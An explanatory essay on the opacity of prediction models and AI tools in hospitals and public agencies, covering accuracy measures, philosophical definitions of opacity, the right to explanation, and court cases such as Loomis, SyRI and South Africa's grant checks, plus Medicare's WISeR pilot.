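# Opacity in AI systems used for public policy and health decisions: transparency, interpretability and reproducibility

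## Prediction models in hospitals and public agencies

A prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a hospital patient will suddenly get worse or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. Hospitals and public agencies use these estimates to decide whom to examine first, whose claim to check and where to send limited staff. Many of the models are built with machine learning methods, in which a computer works out the formula from past cases instead of a specialist writing it by hand.

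A prediction model is opaque to a person who cannot know or understand what they need to about how it produces its outputs. Its owner may keep it secret, it may be too complicated to follow, or there may be some other reason. It can be opaque to a patient, the nurse who receives an alert, the manager who bought the software or the scientist who tries to reproduce a published result. What each of them cannot find out or understand depends on how people build and use the model.

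### From past records to a decision

Three systems in use illustrate the steps. The Epic Deterioration Index comes with the electronic health records software of Epic, the largest US supplier, and warns when a patient on a ward may soon be in danger. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the risk of fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. An advance gives claimants money to live on until their first regular payment. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses REACH VET to search health records for veterans at high risk of suicide.

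Developers start with past records and choose a target, the outcome the model will predict. The records must contain the target, so it often differs somewhat from the outcome people care about. For the Deterioration Index, according to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, the target is any of four events: a call to the rapid response team (specialists who come to a ward in an emergency), a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac or respiratory arrest, or death. Two of the four are decisions by staff, so the model partly predicts what clinicians will do. In the British case, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official description from December 2025, gives the target only as past outcomes of advance requests. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* (2025) also relies on staff decisions. It counts a referral as correct when an official went on to refuse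 the payment, even if the request was honest and the refusal was a mistake.

Next, a computer trains the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the formula, until the outputs fit the known outcomes in the past records as closely as possible. A flexible enough model can do this by fitting chance features of those records that will not recur in new cases. The builders therefore hold back some records as a test set and measure accuracy only on those. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, requires the test data to be distinct from the training data. Many teams also set aside a third portion, usually called "validation" data, to judge when to stop training. *Robust Machine Learning for Colorectal Cancer Risk Prediction and Stratification* points out that other researchers use "validation" for the final test, so readers have to check which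 meaning each author intends.

The finished model takes in a new person's data and returns a score. Epic's software recalculates the Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. The DWP model uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent.

Someone must set the threshold above which a score leads to action. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, first adjusted its alerts because they went off too readily and then settled on three bands, Becker's Hospital Review reported: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. Stanford University Hospital set its threshold for the same index at 65, so a patient who scored 62 would have set off an alert at RWJBarnabas but not at Stanford. The Department of Veterans Affairs selects patients by rank instead. Each month, REACH VET identifies the 0.1% of patients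 with the highest estimated risk, Government Executive (2025) reported, so the number selected does not depend on how high the scores are.

In the last step, a person acts on the model's output, and institutions arrange this very differently. RWJBarnabas sends red alerts straight to the rapid response team rather than to the bedside nurse. DWP sends high-risk requests for advances to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or being shown that a model picked the case. It also mixes in requests from a control group so that a referral alone does not suggest guilt.

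This last step can matter as much as the formula. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the alerts were introduced, deaths among those patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and rapid response teams went to 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. But the hospitals had also trained their staff and changed how alerts reached people, and the researchers credit the combination. A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate what the scores contributed.

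### Reading the accuracy figures

Suppose a hospital tests a deterioration model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom later got worse. The model sends an alert for any score of 60 or more.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got worse | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Did not get worse | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A nurse on the ward would probably ask instead how often an alert is correct, which is 70 times in 160, or 44%.

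Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the hospital lowered it to 45, the model might catch 85 of the 100 but also set off 225 false alarms. *A clinically interpretable machine learning model for early detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 study of an eye disease that diabetes causes, reports a real example. With the threshold at a 10% risk, the model's sensitivity was 64.3% and its specificity 86.3%. At 20%, sensitivity fell to 45.2% and specificity rose to 95.3%. The better setting depends on the clinic, since one with plenty of eye specialists might accept more false alarms than one with a year's waiting list.

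Because both figures change with the threshold, researchers like a measure that does not depend on it. The area under the curve (AUC) is named after a graph that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes it more simply as the probability that a person who had the outcome received a higher score than a person who did not. The 1,000 patients form 90,000 such pairs (100 times 900). If the patient who got worse has the higher score in 78,300 of them, the AUC is 0.87. A model with no predictive ability has an AUC of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

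A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms, because AUC does not account for how rare the outcome is. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that sensitivity depends only on people with the outcome and specificity only on people without it, so a change in the ratio between the two groups does not affect either figure or the AUC. For example, on a ward where 10 in 1,000 patients get worse, a model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 7 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alert in 15 would be correct.

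Public agencies often look for outcomes rarer than that. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP said its staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged advance requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. The department withholds the number of requests the model scores, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch, working from internal documents, puts it at almost a million a year. On those figures, staff rejected roughly one in every 400 requests scored. DWP also reports that the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection. That is a real gain, but if fraud is rare, only a small share of flagged requests may be fraudulent. Without the underlying rates, outsiders cannot work out how many honest claimants waited longer for each fraud that staff stopped. People whom the model flagged and staff then approved waited a median of one extra day.

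### Three very different kinds of model

The word "model" covers objects that differ enormously in how far a person can follow them. At the simple end is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. Say it has five inputs: age, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant,

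z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄ + b₅x₅

and then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds six parameters, the five weights and the constant. A doctor can see from them that a faster heart rate raises the risk and by how much, and can redo the sum for one patient with a calculator.

A neural network stacks many such steps in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. A network for reading X-ray images may have millions of parameters. Even if none of them are secret, an engineer can print out every one and still be unable to explain, in terms a radiologist would use, why a particular image scored high.

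Prediction models in use range from logistic regression to more complex methods. The Deterioration Index is a form of logistic regression, although Epic keeps it proprietary. REACH VET also began as a form of logistic regression. In a presentation on the programme, McCarthy describes how its developers used one procedure to choose the number of predictors and another to select them. The resulting model had 61 predictors, including recent suicide attempts, certain prescriptions and the number of emergency visits, with extra terms for predictors that act in combination. Its successor, REACH VET 2.0, is much more complex. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the developers drew on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors and used ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of many models into one.

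A large language model is also a neural network, usually with billions of parameters. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. A nurse may ask it to summarise a patient's chart before a change of shift, or a caseworker may ask whether a letter supports a claim. Sensitivity and specificity are hard to apply to its answers because they are prose, usually with no score to set a threshold on and no single right summary to count errors against. The output can influence a decision without looking like one. If a summary leaves out an allergy, the doctor who relies on it may never learn that there was an allergy to consider.

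### How widely hospitals and governments use them

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. In 2025, 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 70% used it to predict risks for inpatients, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. The share using generative AI, which produces new text or other content, rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. Most of this use was software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation, but 33% of hospitals used AI to summarise charts for nursing handovers.

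In a survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive models in 2024 said they had evaluated all or most of those models for accuracy, and 57% said they had done so for bias, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. The survey relied on hospitals' own reports and did not measure how good the evaluations were.

Counts for government are rougher. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, and classed 445 of them as "high-impact" (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Nearly half of those 445 belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs, including one titled "Summarization of Clinical Data". Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Medicare, the federal health insurer for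 older Americans, has begun using AI to help review some treatment requests under a pilot programme called WISeR.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 36 of its members for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Governments in 27 of them used AI in public services, 13 used it in making policy, and 15 used generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. A country counts as a user if it has even one system, so these figures show how many governments use AI but give very little indication of how many people it affects.

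### Who needs to understand, and what

Five groups of people have reason to want an account of such a system, and they do not want the same one.

- A patient or claimant needs to know that a model played a part and what counted against them, in enough detail to correct a mistake or challenge the decision.
- A clinician or caseworker needs to judge, often within minutes, whether to rely on the output in the case at hand.
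- A hospital or agency needs to know whether the model works on its own population, and to notice when it stops working.
- A regulator needs evidence of safety and lawfulness that does not rest on the supplier's word.
- A researcher needs the data, the code and the settings, so as to check a reported result.

Transparency means that a given audience can get information about a system, such as its purpose, code, data and tests, or the fact that someone uses it. Interpretability means that a person can read the model's own structure and follow it from input to output. An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output, and it is "post hoc" if a separate method produces it after training. Reproducibility means getting the same result again from the same data and code.

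## What opacity is, and to whom a system is opaque

Whether a system is opaque, or a "black box", depends on the model and also on who is asking, what they want to know and when. For example, Epic keeps the formula of the Epic Deterioration Index secret, so a nurse on the ward cannot work out why a patient scored 62, although an engineer at Epic can.

Philosophers usually start from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which gives two definitions:

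- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at time t if it has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.
- It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if X's own nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

Which elements are "relevant" depends on the person. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, calls an element relevant if a person can cite it to explain the output, and argues that the right elements depend on the person's role. At a bank that uses a model to assess loans, the teller who types in an application has to know what the income and date-of-birth fields mean. The software engineer has to know about the internal variables that turn those inputs into a risk estimate. A printout of every parameter might help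 the engineer but would be useless to the applicant.

An exact definition of opacity has to name a purpose and a time as well as a system and a person. What someone needs to know depends on what they are trying to do, and they may know it one month and not the next. One person can also have several purposes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists three that a doctor might have, taken from the philosopher Maya Krishnan: to justify accepting an output, to check it for bias, and to settle a disagreement with it. The paper points out that figures on a model's reliability can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its output, even if its workings remain obscure. The same figures may be little help in finding out why the model disagrees with the doctor about one patient.

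Humphreys's definition is strict: a system is opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element of it. The first REACH VET model would be opaque both to a doctor who knew 60 of its 61 predictors and to one who knew none. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which vary with a person's knowledge, abilities and purpose, and that essential opacity sets a minimum for that person. Zednik reads Humphreys's "impossible" as impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, the minimum may not be permanent, because better tools could make some systems less opaque.

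### Three causes and their remedies

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell sorted opacity by its cause. An organisation may keep a system secret, for example to protect its business. A person may lack the technical training to read code or statistics. Or machine learning itself may be hard to understand, because of its scale and because it does not work the way people reason.

Burrell's paper is extremely influential, but the blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes it for never defining opacity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, quotes a sentence that comes close to a definition, in which people who receive a decision rarely have "any concrete sense of how or why" the system reached it. Müller observes that this covers only the people who receive the decision.

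A remedy for one cause of opacity usually leaves the others in place. Publishing a system ends its secrecy, and showing it to an inspector in confidence ends the secrecy for that inspector. Neither helps a claimant who cannot read code and who needs training, a plain-language explanation or expert help, such as a statistician working with their lawyer. If experts cannot follow the model either, developers can replace it with a simpler one or study it with special tools. Otherwise, its users have to rely on tests of how well it performs.

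*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) makes a coarser distinction between accidental opacity, which organisations should reduce, and opacity intrinsic to a complex model, which they can only manage. This distinction is useful but easy to abuse. If a hospital buys a neural network when a short points-based score would have worked equally well, the opacity is intrinsic to the model, but the hospital could have avoided it by choosing the score.

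Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who knows, or could find out, the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" if the people subject to the decision do not know the reasons but the institution could find them out. It is "standard" if the experts do not know them either, and "deep" if the experts could not know them even with their best efforts. Müller also separates causes from reasons. Someone who is refused a credit card and asks why wants a justification, and a complete history of the computation might not contain one.

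### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of training to ask what can still be obscure to a skilled person with full access. There are three things such a person might know:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the rules that turn an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
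- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with a particular machine and particular data.

Each can exist without the others. Creel's example for the run is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal this. A hospital equivalent would be a false alarm caused by a monitor sending another patient's blood pressure. Even if the formula and the code were both clear, staff would need the record of that run to find the cause.

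Creel's other example of a run problem comes from criminal courts, where some scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend use the number of prior arrests. If police arrest people of one race more often for the same offences, the score reflects that difference. A defendant's lawyer could study the algorithm and the code without finding this, because the problem lies in how the data were produced.

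Creel also disputes part of Humphreys's account, which describes computations as too fast and complex for people to follow. Creel replies that even the simplest sum on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but anyone can check it afterwards. The real obstacle is size, since checking every step of a long program might take more than a lifetime, and the checker might still not understand how the steps combined to give the result. Tracing one case is not enough either, because the easiest path through a program may be the one that ends at once in an error message.

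Creel adds that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the computer learns. Engineers may understand the learning algorithm very well but hardly understand the one it produces.

### How a model came about, and how it works now

Hatherley and colleagues apply a related distinction by Anders Søgaard to medicine. A model has *training opacity* if experts who inspect it cannot explain how its parameters came from the training data. It has *inference opacity* if they cannot explain why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. They trace training opacity to the sensitivity of learning methods, which can produce a different model if the same records are presented in a different order. Inference opacity arises when a model has more parameters than human short-term memory can handle.

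A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. Suppose a model has only two weights, but the computer adjusted them after each of a million records, in a random order that nobody saved. Anyone can use the finished formula, but no one can say how particular records shaped it. Now suppose a model consists of a million percentages, each calculated by counting records. A clerk could recompute any of them, but nobody could keep enough of them in mind to explain the model's result in a particular case.

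### Four hard cases

Suppose a county buys a scoring system to rank people who are waiting for home care. The system has ten rules, such as two points for living alone and three for a fall in the past year, and the vendor treats them as a trade secret. The vendor's staff understand the system completely. Applicants and caseworkers do not know which facts count or for how much, and the county may not know either if its contract provides only the totals. Müller would call this shallow opacity, because the vendor could give the reasons but does not. Publishing the rules, which fit on one page, would end the opacity, though a court might have to decide whether the vendor must disclose them.

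Outsiders can also sometimes work out a secret scoring formula. If the ten items are known yes-or-no facts and the score is the sum of their points, the totals for ten suitably different cases are enough to calculate the points for each item. A researcher with many case files could do this, but an applicant with only their own could not.

A neural network that reads chest X-rays remains opaque even when its weights are published. Creel explains that someone could trace the response of every neuron and still not know how much each contributed to the result, so the patient, the radiologist and the network's own developers all lack a reason in medical terms. Publishing the weights does let a hospital test the network on past images, without the developer's permission, to find out how often it is right about the hospital's own patients.

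The third case is a logistic regression with five inputs, printed on a card with all its weights, whose training data are unknown. A nurse can work out a patient's risk from the card, but not whether the model learned from adults or children, or whether "got worse" meant a cardiac arrest or a doctor's decision to move someone to intensive care. The hospital cannot judge how closely its patients resemble the patients in the training data. The people whose records trained the model, whom Zednik calls "data-subjects", may never learn that anyone used their records.

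This case does not fit neatly into Burrell's scheme. If the developers are withholding the data, the cause is secrecy. But if they lost the file years ago, none of Burrell's causes applies: nobody is hiding anything, the nurse has all the training the formula requires, and the model is tiny. A missing record therefore has to count as a fourth cause. A missing record is also not quite the same as Søgaard's training opacity, because a logistic regression normally has one best-fitting set of weights, which anyone who had the data and knew the method could recompute.

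In the last case, a caseworker uses a commercial language model over the internet to summarise claimants' letters. Before it receives a letter, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider or the company that built the software. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors and found that they consist mostly of operational details, with much less about values or refusals. Such details can matter to a claimant. If the prompt limits summaries to 100 words, for example, the caseworker might not read about a disability mentioned on the second page of a letter. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most providers keep their system prompts confidential, though some publish them. Providers can also change them at short notice, often to fix a new problem.

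The model behind the service can change too. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied what nine providers of such models disclose about changes after release. One model name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Five of the nine providers documented a way to request a fixed version, which solves part of the problem. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the provider's published safety evaluation. A setting that reduces random variation between answers cannot keep the same version in service. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covered only public information, so an agency with its own contract may be able to find out more.

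The caseworker does not know the model's instructions, and the agency may be unable to tell whether the system it tested in March is still in use in June. The claimant may not know that a model shortened the letter. The provider knows the instructions and the version, but its engineers have trouble explaining why the model removed a particular sentence. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes this as a problem of speed, because neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output in real time. If Creel is right, slowing the model down would not help much.

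The time in Humphreys's definition also matters here. San Pedro describes how a person can learn more about an opaque process until it becomes transparent. With a hosted language model, the opposite can happen, because an agency may learn enough about the system for its purposes and then lose that knowledge when the provider changes it.

### Readable, accurate and reproducible are different things

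A model can be readable and still be wrong. If the home-care score gave points for past visits from social services, people whom the service had neglected would end up at the bottom of the list, even though everyone could see the rule. Being able to read the rule makes the mistake easier to find, but only if someone checks.

Openness does not guarantee correct code either. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation with two widely used software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

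An opaque model can be accurate. A tester needs only the scores and the true outcomes to calculate sensitivity, specificity or AUC. A hospital can therefore establish that a secret or incomprehensible model performs well on its patients, although this does not explain why a particular patient scored high.

A model can be open but irreproducible. A team might publish its code and final weights but be unable to share the patient records it trained the model on, or it might have forgotten to save the random seed. Other researchers could then use the model freely but not recreate it. A secret points score can still be reproducible for its vendor, who can get the same total for the same applicant every time.

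### What each audience may be unable to find out

The table gives examples for the five audiences and for four causes of opacity: Burrell's three and the missing record.

| Audience | Secrecy | Lack of training | Scale and working of the model | Missing or outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or claimant | Which facts counted against them | What a published formula means for their case | The reason for their result in ordinary terms | Which version handled their case |
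| Clinician or caseworker | What goes into the score, or what the system prompt asks for | What an error rate implies for the person in front of them | Whether this output rests on a sound reason | Whether their past experience of the tool still applies |
| Hospital or agency | The supplier's formula and test results | Whether the supplier's tests were good enough | Which kinds of case the model will get wrong | Whether the version it tested is still in use |
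| Regulator | Whatever the supplier need not hand over | What the code does, if it has no specialist staff | Whether a forbidden factor affects results indirectly | Which version a safety report describes |
| Researcher | The data, code and settings | What the recorded facts mean in medicine or benefits law | How the parameters combine to give an output | How the developers arrived at the parameters |

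## Reasons owed to the person a decision affects

People who never learn which facts counted against them cannot point out that one of those facts is wrong. Many lawyers and philosophers therefore argue that some decisions should never rest on an opaque system alone. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A body with power over someone owes that person reasons, in enough detail to check the decision and contest it.
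2. An opaque system cannot supply such reasons.
3. Therefore the body may not let an opaque system decide alone.

The best-known legal argument for giving people these reasons is Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008). Due process is the US Constitution's guarantee that government will follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court applied it to welfare payments, so an agency has to give notice and a hearing before it stops them. Citron argued that automation can make both useless even when the agency still provides them, because the notice may not mention the rule the computer applied and the official at the hearing may have no way to find out. In Colorado, the programmers who turned benefits law into software got more than 900 rules wrong, and the system went on to make hundreds of thousands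 of incorrect decisions. Among other remedies, Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision and that hearing officers be required to explain in detail why they relied on the computer.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) makes a moral case that does not depend on any constitution. It starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their own interests to an institution that has power over their lives. They need explanations before a decision so that they can plan, for example by collecting the evidence a benefits office will want, and afterwards so that they can correct mistakes and hold someone responsible. For Vredenburgh, a full explanation covers the institution's rules, the justification for them and how they led to the result.

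### Testing the premises

The first premise is plausible, but the duty is stronger in some cases than in others. Under Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), US courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of an extra safeguard and the burden on the government. A disabled person who may lose home care has a much better claim to detailed reasons than someone whose payment arrives a day late. *No Right to an Explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) goes further and argues that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation.

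Fraud teams also have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since publishing the warning signs they look for would help people avoid them. This may justify withholding the reasons for checking a claim, but it is a much weaker justification for withholding the reasons for refusing one.

The premise fits some medical decisions better than others. A patient who dislikes a doctor's advice can decline the treatment or ask another doctor, so the doctor has less power than a benefits agency. But patients have no such choice when a health service rations care. In Britain, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score helps decide which patient is offered a donated liver, and patients cannot opt out of the ranking, although they can decline the liver.

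The second premise is false for many of the systems it is meant to cover. For example, a county that buys a secret points score could require disclosure in its contract. The premise is more convincing for a large neural network, but even then an agency might be able to tell people what change in their data would have changed the result.

Even a readable formula does not always give reasons. Suppose a claimant learns that their care budget was cut by $4,000 because they live with a relative. They now know the cause of the cut, but they may still want to know why the state thinks a relative's presence reduces the need for paid care. Müller's distinction between causes and reasons applies here, and Vredenburgh's version of the right to explanation would entitle the claimant to both.

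The conclusion depends heavily on the word "alone". If an official reviews the evidence afresh and gives written reasons for refusing a claim, the claimant has something to contest, even if an opaque model selected the case. DWP's arrangement for Universal Credit advances, which hides the score from staff, works roughly like this. The claimant can challenge the refusal but not the selection or the delay that came with it. An arrangement in which the official sees the score and usually follows it is much less reassuring, because the written reasons may have little to do with why the claim failed.

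### Are human officials any clearer?

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), object that people often hold machines to a higher standard than humans. We accept an explanation of a judge's decision in terms of the judge's beliefs and goals, without asking for a record of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should aim for a similar level.

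Even those ordinary explanations can be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered. A caseworker may be just as mistaken about why they refused a claim.

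One reply is that officials' reasons are useful even if they don't accurately describe how the officials reached their decisions. A higher court can check whether a judge's written reasons support the sentence, and the next defendant can ask the judge to apply them again. An explanation that software produces after a model's output does not bind the model in this way, because the model will score the next person with the same parameters regardless of the explanation.

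Another reply is that a mistake in software can affect more people than a prejudiced caseworker in one office can. A wrong rule in Colorado's software, for example, affected everyone it applied to. But scale also makes mistakes easier to find and fix, because a tester can run a model on thousands of slightly altered cases, which would be impractical with a caseworker, and one correction fixes the problem everywhere. Scale is therefore a better argument for stricter testing than for giving each person an explanation.

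Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, argue for holding algorithms to a higher standard than humans in some situations. The objection of Zerilli and colleagues counts against requiring complete knowledge of how a model works internally, but it does not excuse much of what agencies have done, even if algorithms only have to meet the human standard. Officials usually have to give written reasons for refusing a benefit, so a system that sends out a refusal without reasons falls below that standard.

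### What courts have decided

Courts have ruled on several of these systems, and most were far simpler than a neural network.

| System | What it produced | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Wisconsin | Risk that a defendant would reoffend | A statistical formula fitted to past cases, with secret details |
| Medicaid budget tool, Idaho | A yearly budget for a disabled person's care | A regression formula in a spreadsheet |
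| SyRI, Netherlands | Reports of people at higher risk of fraud | Linked government records and secret risk indicators; the state denied that the system learned by itself |
| Social Relief of Distress grant checks, South Africa | Approval or refusal | A fixed income limit, with checks of bank accounts and government databases |

COMPAS and the Idaho tool count as machine learning only in the broad sense that a computer calculated their weights from past data. The South African checks were simple rules.

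In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis challenged the six-year prison sentence he received in Wisconsin after pleading guilty to two charges. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The company that owned COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed the answers used to produce the scores, and Loomis argued that this violated due process.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the same sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing the scores must warn about their weaknesses, including the secrecy about how they are calculated. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Wisconsin ruling gives a defendant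 only part of what the first premise requires, because Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer but could not have argued that a correct one counted for too much.

In K.W. v. Armstrong, Idaho adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to their home care budgets under Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. The state's notices did not explain the cuts, and the state at first called the formula behind them a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose it. Richard Eppink, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, later told the American Civil Liberties Union that the developers had thrown out about two-thirds of their records because of errors and gaps before they built the formula. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable and that its use violated due process. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

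The budget formula was simple enough to put in a spreadsheet, but its flaws came from how the state had built it, so a recipient would not have found them by redoing the calculation. Finding them took a court order, experts and years of litigation. A right to reasons may therefore be of little use to someone without access to that kind of help.

SyRI combined government records on work, debts, benefits, housing and other matters to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The Dutch state refused to publish the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to avoid it. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the system too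 hard to check. It could not even verify the state's account of what kind of system SyRI was, because the state had not disclosed the model. The secrecy was therefore a reason to rule against the government, whereas the Wisconsin court had treated it as something for judges to keep in mind. The Dutch state did not appeal.

South Africa's grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. They have to apply online, and the social security agency excludes anyone who appears to have an income above R624, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). Under one test, any bank deposit could count as income, even a temporary loan or money the applicant had received for someone else, as Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Applicants could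 appeal, but only online.

Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that the target group included 18.3 million people. The government had also changed the income limit, so the fall does not show how many refusals were mistakes. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the organisations that sued claim that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. If both figures are right, the appeals could have corrected very few of the errors.

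In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant as the court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The judges asked whether an online-only system unfairly excluded people without phones or digital skills. By 25 November the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given its judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

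Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision on its grounds. In the South African case, applicants needed a chance to explain a deposit to someone who could change the result. Publishing the rule would not have given them that chance, and an applicant who fully understood the rule could still lose.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI, raises the same questions in health care. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, which is an insurer's agreement in advance to pay for a treatment. Since 1 January 2026, private technology companies have reviewed requests for 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Providers can skip the request, but then they face a review before Medicare pays. The pilot excludes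 emergency care.

Much of what outsiders know about Medicare's AI experiment comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for records in January and sued in March after receiving none. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) calls the AI's workings opaque and says the public knows little about its training data. CMS began to hand over documents, and EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes at least 800 more pages that followed in October.

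The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, up to 20% according to the complaint. They lose the payment if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also reduces it for poor quality scores, but EFF found in the records that this reduction is only 5% to 10%. At the top rate, a company that blocks a $1,000 procedure would earn $200, and a 10% penalty would leave it with $180. A successful appeal therefore costs the company much more than a poor quality score, but patients and doctors have to know enough to bring one.

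CMS says companies should answer requests within 72 hours, but according to EFF, one went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March to demand explanations or corrections. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, and Virtix, in Washington, had sent some that were blank or incomplete. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. Even if that is true, a doctor who receives a blank letter, or none, isn't told the reasons for the decision and so can't contest them.

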